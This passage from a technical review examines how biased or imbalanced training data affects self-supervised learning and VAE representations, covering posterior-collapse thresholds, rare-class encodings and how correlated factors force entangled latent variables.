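
The self-supervised methods learn to ignore whatever the random alterations change, so somebody also has to know which changes are harmless. Shi and colleagues normally altered the colours of the images, but did not do so for CdSprites because colour was one of the factors they wanted to recover.

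### Rare classes

Some training sets contain few examples of certain classes, which is a different problem from missing combinations or new hospitals. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*. They made unbalanced versions of two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. In the most extreme versions, the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest in CIFAR-10 and 400 times as frequent in ImageNet. They varied the number of images separately, so they could compare balanced and unbalanced sets of the same size. They trained supervised networks and two self-supervised methods, MoCo v2 and SimSiam.

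Their measure is the relative accuracy gap,

Δ(n, r) = (A(n, 1) − A(n, r)) / A(n, 1)

where n is the number of training images, r is the frequency of the rarest class divided by that of the commonest, and A is the accuracy after training. If a balanced set gives 80% and an unbalanced one gives 72%, the gap is 10%. They measured accuracy in two ways. For the original classes, they trained a linear head on balanced data. For new tasks, such as telling apart species of birds or models of cars, they continued training the whole network on the new images.

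Self-supervised learning had a smaller gap in every configuration, but as in the FMoW results, a smaller gap did not always mean higher accuracy. Supervised networks were more accurate on the original classes when the training set was reasonably large, while self-supervised networks did better on new tasks.

Liu and colleagues explain the smaller gap by what the methods learn from the common classes. In their simplified setting, two common classes differ along one direction, e₁. Both also vary along a second direction, e₂, which doesn't help distinguish them. A rare third class stands out only along e₂. A supervised model learns e₁ from the common classes but misses e₂, because it has so few examples of the third class that it overfits to their noise. A self-supervised model learns both directions from the common classes, because the data vary strongly along both. Liu and colleagues prove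 that when there are few enough rare examples, the supervised features capture almost none of e₂ and the self-supervised features capture almost all of it.

The same reasoning could apply to the rivers. A river that bends left overall is rare in the biased drawings, but individual left turns still occur in rivers that mostly turn right. An encoder that learned to represent individual turns from common rivers could also represent a rare river. This mechanism would not help if a rare input had a feature that never varied among the common ones. The comparison did not include VAEs. A linear autoencoder, however, also keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so the proof's basic idea should apply to it too.

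However, some self-supervised losses penalise features that divide the images into groups of unequal size, even if those features are meaningful. A model could make two views of an image match by giving every image the same output, so these methods also need something that spreads the outputs out. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) prove that this makes several popular losses variants of K-means, a clustering method that works best when clusters contain similar numbers of points. For SimCLR, the proof needs some additional assumptions.

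To test this, they trained on ImageNet but changed which images appeared together in each small batch. Normal batches drew on 960 classes, while the unbalanced ones contained 8 classes for SimCLR and 2 for MSN and VICReg. Every image was still equally likely to appear over the course of training. The unbalanced batches reduced ImageNet accuracy by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for both MSN and VICReg. A masked autoencoder (MAE), which reconstructs hidden parts of an image, lost 0.1 points. Since the dataset as a whole stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of the loss but doesn't measure what a biased dataset would do.

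In a second experiment, Assran and colleagues changed the dataset itself by putting a handwritten digit in the corner of each photograph. Some digits were more common than others, though the most common was only about three times as frequent as the rarest. A version of MSN that favoured clusters of equal size discarded the digit. The model kept the digit when they replaced this preference with one for cluster sizes that matched the digits' actual frequencies.

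The repair is hard when the bias is unknown. On plant and animal photographs with very unequal numbers per species, a preference for cluster sizes that matched the true class frequencies improved all six test tasks, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. A generic preference for unequal cluster sizes helped less. On ImageNet, which is roughly balanced, the same generic preference reduced accuracy by up to 19.9 points.

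An ordinary VAE should avoid this problem, because its objective averages a separate term for each input and, like the masked autoencoder's, has no term that compares images in a batch. The result is consistent with Liu and colleagues, who found that imbalance harms self-supervised learning, but less than it harms supervised learning.

More recent papers still treat imbalance as a problem for self-supervised methods. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) demonstrates the problem by comparing SimCLR on balanced and unbalanced photographs. Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues write in *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (2026) that self-supervised learning "inherits the coverage of its source data", so its representation is dense around common kinds of image and thin around rare ones. They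 generated extra variants of under-represented images and continued training on the enlarged set. Of the methods they compared, this had the best average over seven tasks on all five kinds of source data they tried, which suggests that the thin coverage does matter.

### Variation that labels help to remove

Labels can also help a model learn what to ignore. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) analyse linear models of inputs in which some components are important and the rest contain only noise. With enough data, a supervised model always learns to disregard the noise, because the noise varies among inputs with the same label. A model trained without labels may fail to do this even with unlimited data, because it also needs random alterations during training that resemble the noise.

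How closely they must resemble it depends on the objective. Consider a special case of their theorem, in which the only alteration is to add more noise of the same kind, multiplied by α. Let λ be the largest variance of any noise component and v the smallest variance of any important one. With unlimited data, a linear model that reconstructs the original input from the altered one keeps exactly the important components if

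α² > λ/v − 1

Without alteration, α is zero and the condition becomes λ < v, so a plain linear autoencoder finds the right components only if each varies more than all of the noise. Any α above zero is enough in this case for a linear model that matches two altered views.

Experiments with deep networks support the same conclusion. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained SimCLR and a supervised network on them, using the same random alterations for both. In fog or frost, SimCLR's accuracy could fall by half, from about 80% to 40%, while the supervised network's stayed relatively stable. On corrupted ImageNet images, the masked autoencoder lost an average of 25.1% of its accuracy between the mildest and the most severe corruption, while DINO, which matches views, lost 10.5%. Knowing the corruption helped. Adding fog to the random alterations raised VICReg's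 accuracy on heavily fogged images from 43.5% to 70.9%.

These results seem to contradict those of Shi and colleagues because the unwanted feature was related to the labels differently in the two studies. Fog affected cars and planes alike, so the labels helped to separate fog from the content. In MNIST-CIFAR, each digit always appeared with the same label, so training on the labels led the network towards the digit. Whether labels help therefore depends on whether the unwanted feature is correlated with them, and somebody who does not know the bias cannot tell this in advance. Neither study tested contamination.

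Self-supervised methods may also be closer to supervised ones than this view implies. Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that one view of an image acts as a label for the other. Anything the two views share, including the background, can help the model match them. They argue that methods that reconstruct hidden parts of an image have the same weakness. To counter it, they built training batches in which an estimate of the irrelevant features was roughly independent of the target. This raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 70.5% to 73.7%, though better accuracy on ordinary test images does not prove that the model relied less on backgrounds.

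Learning without labels can also lead a model to discard features that differ between paired views. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring pairs, such as successive frames of a video. If a car may turn left or right, its next position is hard to predict from the current frame, and a model can reduce its error by leaving the direction out of the representation. In their video experiments, existing methods discarded objects' random accelerations.

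There is some theory of how much a change in the data can cost. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, consider a simple classifier that compares an encoded input with the average encoding of each class. They derive a bound of the form

classification loss ≤ (L − τ)/(1 − τ) + sampling error + shift term

where L is the contrastive loss, which is low when matching views are close together and other pairs are far apart, and τ is the probability that two randomly drawn inputs belong to the same class. The shift term is zero if the average encodings of the classes are the same in training and in use, and it grows at most in proportion to the largest distance that any of them moves.

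That distance depends on the encoder. In MNIST-CIFAR, the average encoding of a car partly reflects the zero beside it, so the average moves when cars also appear with ones. The more strongly an encoder represents the digit, the further the average moves. Alvandi and Rezaei assume a limit on this distance, but their theorem does not show that training without labels would keep it small.

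## The view that the objective gives rare variation little room

A VAE encodes a detail only if doing so improves its reconstructions by enough to outweigh the added divergence from the prior. Encoding variation that is rare in the training data improves few reconstructions, so it may not be worthwhile. If so, a bias can damage a representation just by making some values of a factor rarer, even if every value still occurs in training.

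### The threshold in a linear VAE

In a linear VAE, the encoder's means and the decoder's outputs are linear functions of their inputs, plus constants. The model treats each pixel as the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise of variance s². Let v be the variance of the training images along one direction in the space of images, meaning one pattern of pixels that brighten and darken together.

If no latent variable encodes this direction, the decoder can only output the average, and the expected squared error is v. If a latent variable does encode it, the best settings follow from Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*. The encoding has variance βs²/v, and the decoder reproduces a share 1 − βs²/v of each image's deviation from the average. The squared error falls to βs², and the divergence from the prior averages ½ ln(v/(βs²)). Putting these values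 into the objective gives the net gain from using the latent variable:

gain = (β/2) × [ v/(βs²) − 1 − ln( v/(βs²) ) ]

The gain shrinks to zero as v falls to βs², where the latent variable collapses. If v is smaller still, the formula no longer applies and the best linear VAE ignores the direction altogether. A direction therefore survives only if

v > βs²

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) already implied this condition for the ordinary VAE, where β = 1. As v falls toward the threshold, the decoder gradually reproduces less of a deviation. It reproduces 75% when v is four times βs², but only 9% when v is 1.1 times βs².

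Rarer variation has a smaller v. Suppose a factor has two values, and changing from one to the other alters the image by a fixed pattern whose squared length is D². If one value occurs with probability p, the variance along that pattern is p(1 − p)D². This is 0.25D² when the values are equally common, 0.09D² when one occurs 10% of the time, and about 0.01D² when it occurs 1% of the time.

In the river example, each step turns right with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. If a turn changed the drawing by a fixed pattern, this bias would reduce its variance from 0.25D² to 0.09D², and the largest β at which a linear VAE still encodes the turn would fall by a factor of 2.8. This suggests that a VAE with β above that threshold would treat the few left bends as noise, since whatever the latent variables leave out becomes part of the decoder's noise. The calculation is simplified, because an early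 turn also moves everything drawn after it.

A bias can also make a factor easier to keep. If a value occurs in 1% of cases in the world and a collector who likes variety raises this to 10% in the training data, the factor's variance grows about ninefold.

Wang and Ziyin show that the constants in the encoder and decoder have the same effect as subtracting the average from the data, so a bias that shifts every image by the same amount doesn't affect the threshold. They also show that the threshold doesn't depend on the prior's variance, so a designer who wants to leave more room for rare variation has to lower β or s² rather than widen the prior.

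Lucas and colleagues, however, recommend learning the decoder's variance, s², together with the rest of the model instead of fixing it. In an ordinary linear VAE with k latent variables, the best s² is the average variance of the directions that the model leaves out, and the model keeps the k directions with the largest variance. A factor's variance therefore does not have to exceed a fixed threshold. The model keeps the factor despite a bias in the data if its variance still ranks among the top k, but may drop it in favor of something irrelevant, such as lighting, that varies more in the training images.

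Wang and Ziyin dispute that a fixed s² is the cause of collapse, since a model can collapse or avoid collapse whether or not it learns s². They attribute collapse to the competition between reconstruction and the part of the divergence that penalises large latent means. According to their analysis, learning s² rules out complete collapse on every dataset only if β is below 1, so the guarantee does not cover the ordinary VAE, where β equals 1.

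### Does the threshold hold for deep networks?

Wang and Ziyin tested their condition on nonlinear VAEs with five latent variables, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The five largest variances in these images are 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57. With s² = 1, the linear theory implies that one latent variable drops out as β passes each of these values. The networks collapsed completely at a β of around 5, and the digits they generated became blurrier and more alike as β passed the lower thresholds.

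Lucas and colleagues varied the decoder's noise variance instead, using 200 latent variables for MNIST and 500 for CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. They counted a latent variable as collapsed if its divergence from the prior was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images. The table shows the percentage of collapsed latent variables, first with the noise variance fixed at the given value, then with the variance learned from that starting value.

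| Noise variance | MNIST, fixed | MNIST, learned | CelebA, fixed | CelebA, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9 | 73.8 | 80.6 | 53.3 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 47.9 | 2.5 | 54.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 28.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

With fixed noise, fewer latent variables collapsed as the noise fell, with one exception on CelebA. But keeping all of them led to a much lower ELBO. On MNIST, the average ELBO was about −1,022 with the noise variance fixed at 1 and −38,612 with it fixed at 0.01. The best result, about −1,011, came from a model that learned the variance, starting from 1, and nearly half of its latent variables collapsed.

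The linear theory does not explain the results with learned noise. On MNIST, the learned noise variance ended between 1.18 and 1.32 from all four starting values, yet the share of collapsed latent variables ranged from 23% to 74%. Lucas and colleagues suggest that training gets stuck in local optima. What a deep VAE encodes may therefore depend on how training began as well as the objective.

These experiments support the idea of a threshold, but they provide little evidence about rare variation because neither group changed how often anything occurred in the data. The number of unused latent variables also doesn't show which factors were lost, if any, since a model with 200 latent variables may have more than it needs.

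### The threshold applied to the squares

The threshold may explain the diagonal bands in *Recovering Latent Variables with VAEs despite Training Bias*, the MIT experiment on images of nine squares that became whiter as a parameter μ grew. The following calculation, which is not in the project's write-up, applies the linear theory to the published design.

Each square has 49 pixels with the same brightness. The added noise has a variance of 0.25 in every direction. Along the direction in which all 49 pixels brighten together, the variance of the images is 49 times the variance of the brightness, plus the 0.25 from the noise.

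| μ | Variance of brightness | Times 49 pixels (signal) | Signal plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A linear VAE encodes the squares as long as the last column of the table exceeds βs². The write-up does not state the decoder's variance, s², so we can't calculate the β at which the squares disappear, but the table does show how that limit changes with μ. Compared with μ = 0, the largest β that still works is less than half as large at μ = 2 and about an eighth as large at μ = 4. On a map of β against μ, the boundary between kept and lost squares runs diagonally, and the squares are kept in the corner where both values are low. The project also found the best recovery in that corner.

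If a higher β protected the representation, as the project hypothesized, more biased datasets would tolerate a higher β, but on this boundary they require a lower one. The calculation also fits the observation that models trained on very white images produced white images whatever the latent values, because a collapsed decoder outputs the average training image, which has a brightness of about 0.97 at μ = 4.

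The shift does damage only because the sigmoid flattens as μ grows. If the program had used t directly as the brightness, the brightness would have had a variance of 1 at every μ, and a linear VAE would have encoded the squares equally well each time.

Training time complicates the comparison. In *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) studied a model with a decoder variance of 1, trained on a signal of variance ρ with added noise of variance η. They proved that if β exceeds ρ + η, the collapse persists however long training runs. Below this limit, learning can stall before the signal emerges, and the stall gets longer as β rises. The MIT project stopped every model after 10,000 steps, so some models that looked collapsed may have recovered with more training. The observed boundary could therefore be at a lower β than the true one.

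Ichikawa and Hukushima also found that the model reproduces the signal best when β equals η, however strong the signal is. For the squares, the best value of βs² is therefore 0.25 at every μ. A stronger bias would leave less room for error above this optimum. The squares disappear when βs² reaches about 2.4 at μ = 0, but only 0.30 at μ = 4. Below 0.25, the model starts to fit the noise. So the linear theory gives a reason to choose β more carefully on biased data, but not to raise it.

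### When a rare class gets its own encoding

A linear VAE responds only to variances, so it can treat one very unusual image in a hundred the same as a slight variation that affects every image. A nonlinear VAE can do better because it can use a separate region of its latent space for the unusual images.

Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, analyses a simple model of this. Every class consists of a single image a_j, its prototype, which makes up a share π_j of the data. The encoder gives each class one Gaussian distribution q_j(z), and the decoder may be any function. With squared error, the best output at a latent point z is

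f(z) = Σ r_j(z) a_j, where r_j(z) = π_j q_j(z) / Σ π_i q_i(z)

Here r_j(z) is the probability that an encoding found at z came from class j. The decoder therefore blends the class prototypes, weighting each by how common its class is and how densely that class is encoded at z. Suppose a class with 1% of the data and a class with 99% have the same encoding density at some point. The decoder's output there is 99% the common image and 1% the rare one. For an even blend, the rare class needs 99 times the density of the common one.

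If both classes have the same encoding, this blend is all the decoder ever produces, and the rare class is practically invisible. Whether the model does better by separating them depends on

χ = D² / (2βs²)

where D² is now the squared distance between the two prototypes. A large χ means that confusing the classes is costly compared with the penalty for telling them apart, and lowering β raises it.

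Kalinin calculates two thresholds for χ. Above the first, a separate encoding of the rare class gives a lower loss than the mixed one. Above the second, the mixed encoding becomes unstable, so any slight separation of the classes grows during training.

| Share of the data | Separation lowers the loss above | Mixed encoding is unstable above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.28 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 3.97 | 5.6 |
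| 3% | 5.94 | 17.2 |
| 1% | 7.46 | 50.5 |

The second threshold is 1/(2π(1 − π)), where π is the rare class's share. By the definition of χ, χ exceeds this threshold when π(1 − π)D² > βs², which is exactly the linear condition for a factor with two values. The linear theory thus describes when a small separation starts to improve the objective, but for rare classes it greatly overestimates the χ needed for a large separation to do so.

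The first threshold grows slowly, at about 1.6 ln(1/π). This makes sense because signaling that an input belongs to a class with a 1% share takes roughly ln(100) = 4.6 nats. These nats add to the loss only when such an input occurs, which is also when the model gains from better reconstruction. Kalinin's value of 7.46 is higher because Gaussian encodings must be precise to keep the classes apart, and even then they overlap a little.

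Training can get stuck between the two thresholds. Suppose a separate encoding for a 1% class lowers the loss once β is below 7. In Kalinin's model, training that starts from the mixed encoding is sure to leave it only when β is below about 1. Between 1 and 7, the classes have to move far apart before the loss falls, and gradient descent takes small steps. The range is narrow for a 10% class, like the left bends in the biased rivers. For a 0.1% class, Kalinin's formulas put the thresholds at about 11 and 500.

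For very rare classes, the objective is therefore less of an obstacle than the path training has to take. Changes that help training could then matter as much as the final value of β. In Kalinin's calculations, the range narrows if the common class already varies along a continuous factor. For a class with a 3% share, the mixed encoding then becomes unstable at a χ of about 5 to 7 instead of 17. In another calculation, a class with a 2% share stayed mixed with its neighbours with one latent variable but separated from them with two.

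One might also start training with a low β, so that the rare class separates, and raise β afterwards. Ichikawa and Hukushima analyse such schedules for a linear VAE and find that they can speed up training but lead to the same final state. However, a linear VAE has no second stable state in which to get stuck, so their result does not show whether such a schedule would help with rare classes. Lucas and colleagues report that, in their experience with deep VAEs, latent variables typically collapsed again when the penalty returned to its normal weight.

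### What a small region can still hold

Even when a rare class has its own encoding, it occupies only a small region of the latent space. In an ideally trained VAE, the latent values over the whole training set average zero and have variance 1. So if one of two classes has 5% of the data, the centre of its encoding lies 19 times as far from the origin as the centre of the common class. In Kalinin's model, the rare class's encoding is also much narrower. The rare class therefore lies in the tail of the prior, where samples from the prior seldom fall.

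At χ = 40, a class with 5% of the data occupies about 0.9% of the prior. At χ = 4,000, it occupies 0.2%, so it appears in one generated image in 500, compared with one training image in 20. Lowering β helps the encoder distinguish the rare class, but once the class is separate, it also makes the model generate the class even less often.

Kalinin points out that such an island can still hold detailed information. In one calculation, a single latent variable captured 97% of the variation within a rare class when that class made up between 1% and 10% of the data. The reconstruction error and the divergence from the prior are both averaged over the data, so rarity reduces the benefit of encoding a detail and the penalty for it by the same proportion. If a class overlaps little with others, the model encodes a factor within it when the factor's variance within the class exceeds βs², however rare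 the class is.

In a linear VAE, a factor that varies only within a 1% class contributes just a hundredth of its within-class variance to v. A nonlinear VAE that has separated the class can instead encode the factor as if the class were the whole dataset. Its encodings of rare inputs could therefore be quite informative, even though random samples from the model almost never resemble those inputs.

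Kalinin's narrow islands seem to conflict with the imbalanced regression finding, described earlier, that a β-VAE gives rare values wider encodings. The two results may describe different stages of separation: a rare value that the model barely distinguishes has an encoding close to the wide prior, while a fully separated class has a narrow one. The regression work also concerned continuous values, where the model can encode rare values much like the common values near them.

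A rare class that looks like a blend of two common ones can get more than its proportional room. Kalinin used a circle and a square as the common shapes and a rounded square as the rare one. The decoder has to pass through blends of the two common shapes between their latent regions, and one of these blends already resembles a rounded square. The rare shape can be represented in this transition without being the most probable class at any latent point. If it is common enough, it forms its own layer between the other two. At a share of 3% and χ = 40, this layer occupied 5.6% of the prior.

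These outcomes depend on how the objective compares images. When Kalinin blurred the shapes before comparing them, the rounded square came much closer to a circle–square blend, and at some frequencies it no longer had its own region. In a VAE with a pixelwise error, a rare feature that changes few pixels is at a similar disadvantage, because D² is small. A small tumour in a scan would need a lower β than an equally rare background.

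The formulas for the blended output and the second threshold are exact for this model, while the first threshold and the shares of the prior come from optimising it numerically. Real classes, however, contain many different images, and real decoders can't represent every function. Kalinin's experiments with trained networks concern other parts of the theory, such as the boundary between two digits and the effect of rotating images, and don't vary how common a class is. Some of their results also depart from the idealised model. As β increased, the encodings of the digits 0 and 1 moved together, as expected, but the measured boundary between them became narrower instead of wider. Kalinin attributes this partly to the measurement, which used only the means of the encodings. The numbers for rare classes are best read as predictions not yet tested on trained VAEs.

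### Features that crowd out others

Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues (2020), in *Jigsaw-VAE*, looked for the effect in trained networks. They suspected that VAEs concentrate on frequent, dominant features because doing so easily improves the objective. To counter this, they cut each image into 16 tiles and shuffled them before encoding, but still required the decoder to produce the original image. Reconstructing the image from shuffled tiles requires the model to use local structure that it might otherwise ignore.

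They trained several VAEs on CelebA, generated 5,000 faces from each, and used a separate classifier to count how many showed a given attribute. They then measured the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the attribute's share of the generated faces and its share of the training data. The table gives the results for the three rarest attributes they list.

| Attribute | Share of training data | VAE | β-VAE | Jigsaw-VAE |
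|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 6.46% | 6.24 | 5.38 | 6.00 |
| Grey hair | 4.24% | 2.76 | 3.98 | 0.74 |
| Bald | 2.28% | 2.04 | 1.22 | 1.60 |

The measure does not show whether a model generates too much or too little of something. Taghanaki and colleagues interpret these differences as shortfalls. If they are right, only about 0.2% of the ordinary VAE's faces had glasses, a thirtieth of the share in the training data, and baldness was nearly as scarce. Shuffling the tiles largely restored grey hair but restored few of the glasses.

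Jigsaw-VAE's overall improvement is uncertain. The published average distance from the training data over six attributes is 9.76 for the ordinary VAE and 7.33 for Jigsaw-VAE. But the six entries printed for the ordinary VAE average 7.65, so either the published average or one of the entries is wrong. If the entries are right, the two models' averages are almost equal.

VAEs also tend to produce blurred images, and a classifier may overlook thin spectacle frames in a blurred face, so some of the glasses counted as missing may only be blurred. Even so, the pattern resembles Kalinin's islands, in which a rare class receives less than its share of the prior.

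Another of their tests suggests that the encoder still represented glasses. They encoded a face with glasses and one without, then decoded points along the line between them. With the ordinary VAE, the glasses appeared in the first two images, then vanished abruptly. The model could reconstruct glasses from the right latent values, though it rarely generated them at random. Both results would follow if faces with glasses occupied a narrow region of the latent space with a sharp boundary, but a single pair of faces is weak evidence for this. With another VAE variant, which learns a more flexible prior, the glasses did not appear at all.

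The β-VAE matched the training data more closely than the ordinary VAE on glasses and baldness but less closely on grey hair, and Taghanaki and colleagues judged its faces less realistic. Kalinin's model allows for this mixed result. A higher β makes it harder for a rare class to have its own region, but any region it does have takes up more of the prior.

In a second experiment, one feature crowded out another even though neither was rare. Taghanaki and colleagues gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and trained VAEs that also sort images into clusters. They measured how well the clusters matched the digits by normalised mutual information, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match. The ordinary VAE scored 0.89 on test digits in their training colours, but 0.18 when all the test digits had the same colour. The β-VAE fell from 0.88 to practically zero, and Jigsaw-VAE fell from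 0.95 to 0.38. Given a yellow 6, the models other than Jigsaw-VAE tended to draw something like a 5, the digit that had been yellow in training.

The clusters evidently reflected colour, a large and uniform signal, rather than shape. The encodings may still have contained information about shape, since Taghanaki and colleagues did not train a new classifier on them to check. In the similar MNIST-CIFAR test described earlier, autoencoders kept much of the information about the photograph, and a retrained linear head could use it.

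The improvement from Jigsaw-VAE also depended on knowing the bias. For the digits, the researchers shuffled the colour channels as well as the tiles, which made colour unreliable during training. They could do this because they had chosen colour as the dominant feature. If the bias were unknown, researchers wouldn't know in advance which feature to disrupt.

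## The view that correlated data forces factors to mix

Even a VAE with enough latent variables for every factor may not give each factor its own. If the factors are independent, many models that mix them have the same likelihood as one that separates them. If the factors are correlated in the training data, a VAE with a factorised prior can fit the data perfectly only by mixing them.

### Why the likelihood cannot single out the true factors

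Suppose two factors, a and b, are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the origin, so rotation doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that receives these two numbers can rotate them back and produce the same image as from a and b. Both models give every image the same probability, but one has a latent variable for each factor and the other mixes both factors in each latent variable. Other angles give further models with the same likelihood.

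In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended this argument to any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. They convert each variable to a standard Gaussian, rotate the result and convert it back. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, yet each depends on all of the old ones. Since infinitely many rotations do this, no method can identify from unlabelled images alone which of the equivalent models contains the true factors. A larger sample doesn't help, just as it can't separate the selection weights from the true distribution in Sun and Wang's argument.

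Disentanglement is still possible in practice under the theorem, but something besides the likelihood has to favour the right model, and that preference has to suit the data. In a VAE, some of it comes from the encoder, which, as noted earlier, favours latent variables with perpendicular effects. According to earlier work cited by Träuble and colleagues, VAEs tend to find principal components locally, which are the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

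That preference is not very dependable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six VAE methods designed for disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, since neither the reconstruction error nor the ELBO consistently predicted disentanglement.

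### What correlation adds

Träuble and colleagues prove that when the true factors are not independent, a model can match the training distribution exactly if and only if its latent variables are entangled. They assume that the prior is fixed and factorised, and that some smooth, invertible function turns the factors into latent variables that follow the prior. A disentangled model therefore always has a lower likelihood than the best entangled models, whereas with independent factors it would tie with many of them.

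Suppose height h and foot length f, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. In a disentangled model, one latent variable depends only on h and the other only on f. Rescaling each factor separately leaves the correlation at 0.9. Nonlinear invertible transformations of each factor can't make them independent either, because if some invertible function of h were independent of some invertible function of f, then h and f would be independent too.

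The sum and the difference, however, are independent. (h + f)/√2 has variance 1.9, and (h − f)/√2 has variance 0.1. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives two independent standard Gaussians, which match the prior exactly. One latent variable encodes overall size, and the other encodes how large the feet are for the person's height.

A model could instead keep h in one latent variable and put f − 0.9h, the part of foot length that height doesn't predict, in the other. Correlation therefore rules out a separate latent variable for each factor but doesn't determine how the factors mix. A VAE tends to align its latent variables with principal components, which can separate independent factors. In this example the principal components are the sum and difference, so the same tendency would mix the correlated factors.

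A disentangled model loses likelihood because it generates tall people with small feet as often as tall people with large feet. In the proof, the loss is the divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the distribution the model implies. For the best disentangled model, this equals the mutual information between the factors, which for two Gaussians with correlation ρ is

loss = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

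The loss is 0.83 nats per image at a correlation of 0.9, 0.14 at 0.5, and 0.02 at 0.2. These figures assume that each image fully determines its factors, and the loss is smaller if noise obscures them. If something else, such as the encoder, slightly favors disentanglement, its effect could therefore outweigh that of a weak correlation but perhaps not that of a strong one.

The proposition requires a smooth function of the factors, so it does not directly cover a discrete factor such as shape. It also applies to the exact likelihood, whereas a VAE maximises a lower bound, often with β above 1. Träuble and colleagues conclude only that such methods might be biased against disentanglement, and they ran experiments to test this.

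### Training on correlated factors

They trained 2,880 models, using the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues with six regularisation settings and five random seeds each. The data came from five variants of three datasets: dSprites; Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated objects in a coloured room; and MPI3D, which contains images of a robot arm. In each variant, one pair of factors was correlated. If both factors are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of drawing the values c₁ and c₂ together is

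p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − c₂)² / (2σ²) )

A smaller σ keeps the two values closer together. Träuble and colleagues used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and also trained models on uncorrelated data. For factors with many evenly spaced values, these settings give correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Every combination has a nonzero probability, but at σ = 0.2 two matching extreme values are about 270,000 times as likely as two opposite ones, so the rarest combinations are in the support of the training distribution only in a formal sense.

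To measure entanglement, the researchers trained decision trees to predict the factors from the latent variables and recorded how heavily the trees relied on each latent variable for each factor. They then ignored links weaker than a threshold and raised the threshold until no chain of shared latent variables connected the two factors. The score is the threshold at which this happens, so a higher score means the factors are harder to separate. The table gives averages over 180 models per setting.

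| Dataset and correlated pair | No correlation | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 | Other pairs (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of the arm | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.16 |

On Shapes3D, the correlated pair's score rose almost fivefold, while the other pairs' scores hardly changed. At the weakest correlation, the models still mostly separated the two factors, consistent with the small loss in likelihood. The two remaining variants correlated the object's colour with its size or with the viewing angle. At σ = 0.2, these pairs scored 0.29 and 0.25, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for other pairs.

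The effect on dSprites and MPI3D looks much smaller, but for dSprites this depends on the measure. When Träuble and colleagues used mutual information instead of the trees' reliance on each latent variable, the dSprites score rose from 0.14 to 0.34, more than the Shapes3D score, which rose from 0.17 to 0.28. The MPI3D score rose only from 0.49 to 0.54.

They also changed one latent variable at a time and looked at the decoded images. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, two latent variables typically each changed both size and viewing angle. One changed them along the main line of the correlation and the other across it, like the sum and difference in the example of height and foot length.

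Standard disentanglement metrics mostly failed to detect this. Averaged over all factors, they showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. Even on the correlated pair alone, only the DCI metric clearly tracked the entanglement. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported that the β-TCVAE can disentangle correlated angles of a face, but they relied on one of these averaged metrics and did not examine the latent variables closely. Träuble and colleagues therefore question that finding.

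The proposition doesn't cover methods that don't require independent latent variables. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) describes a method that exchanges random latent variables between two images and decodes the result. It trains the networks so that the new image looks realistic and the encoder recovers the exchanged values from it. Any combination of latent values must be possible, but the combinations don't have to be equally common, and the latent variables don't have to be independent. If requiring independence causes correlated factors to mix, such a method should keep them apart better than a VAE does. Testing this would require examining the correlated pair itself, not an average over all factors.

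Träuble and colleagues also measured fairness by treating one factor of each correlated pair as a protected attribute and testing how much predictions of the other factor depended on it. This unfairness score rose with the strength of the correlation. Some dependence is unavoidable when the two factors are correlated, since even perfect predictions then differ between groups. However, models trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor had much lower scores at the same correlations, so mixing probably accounts for much of the unfairness.

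### Independence is the wrong target even with labels

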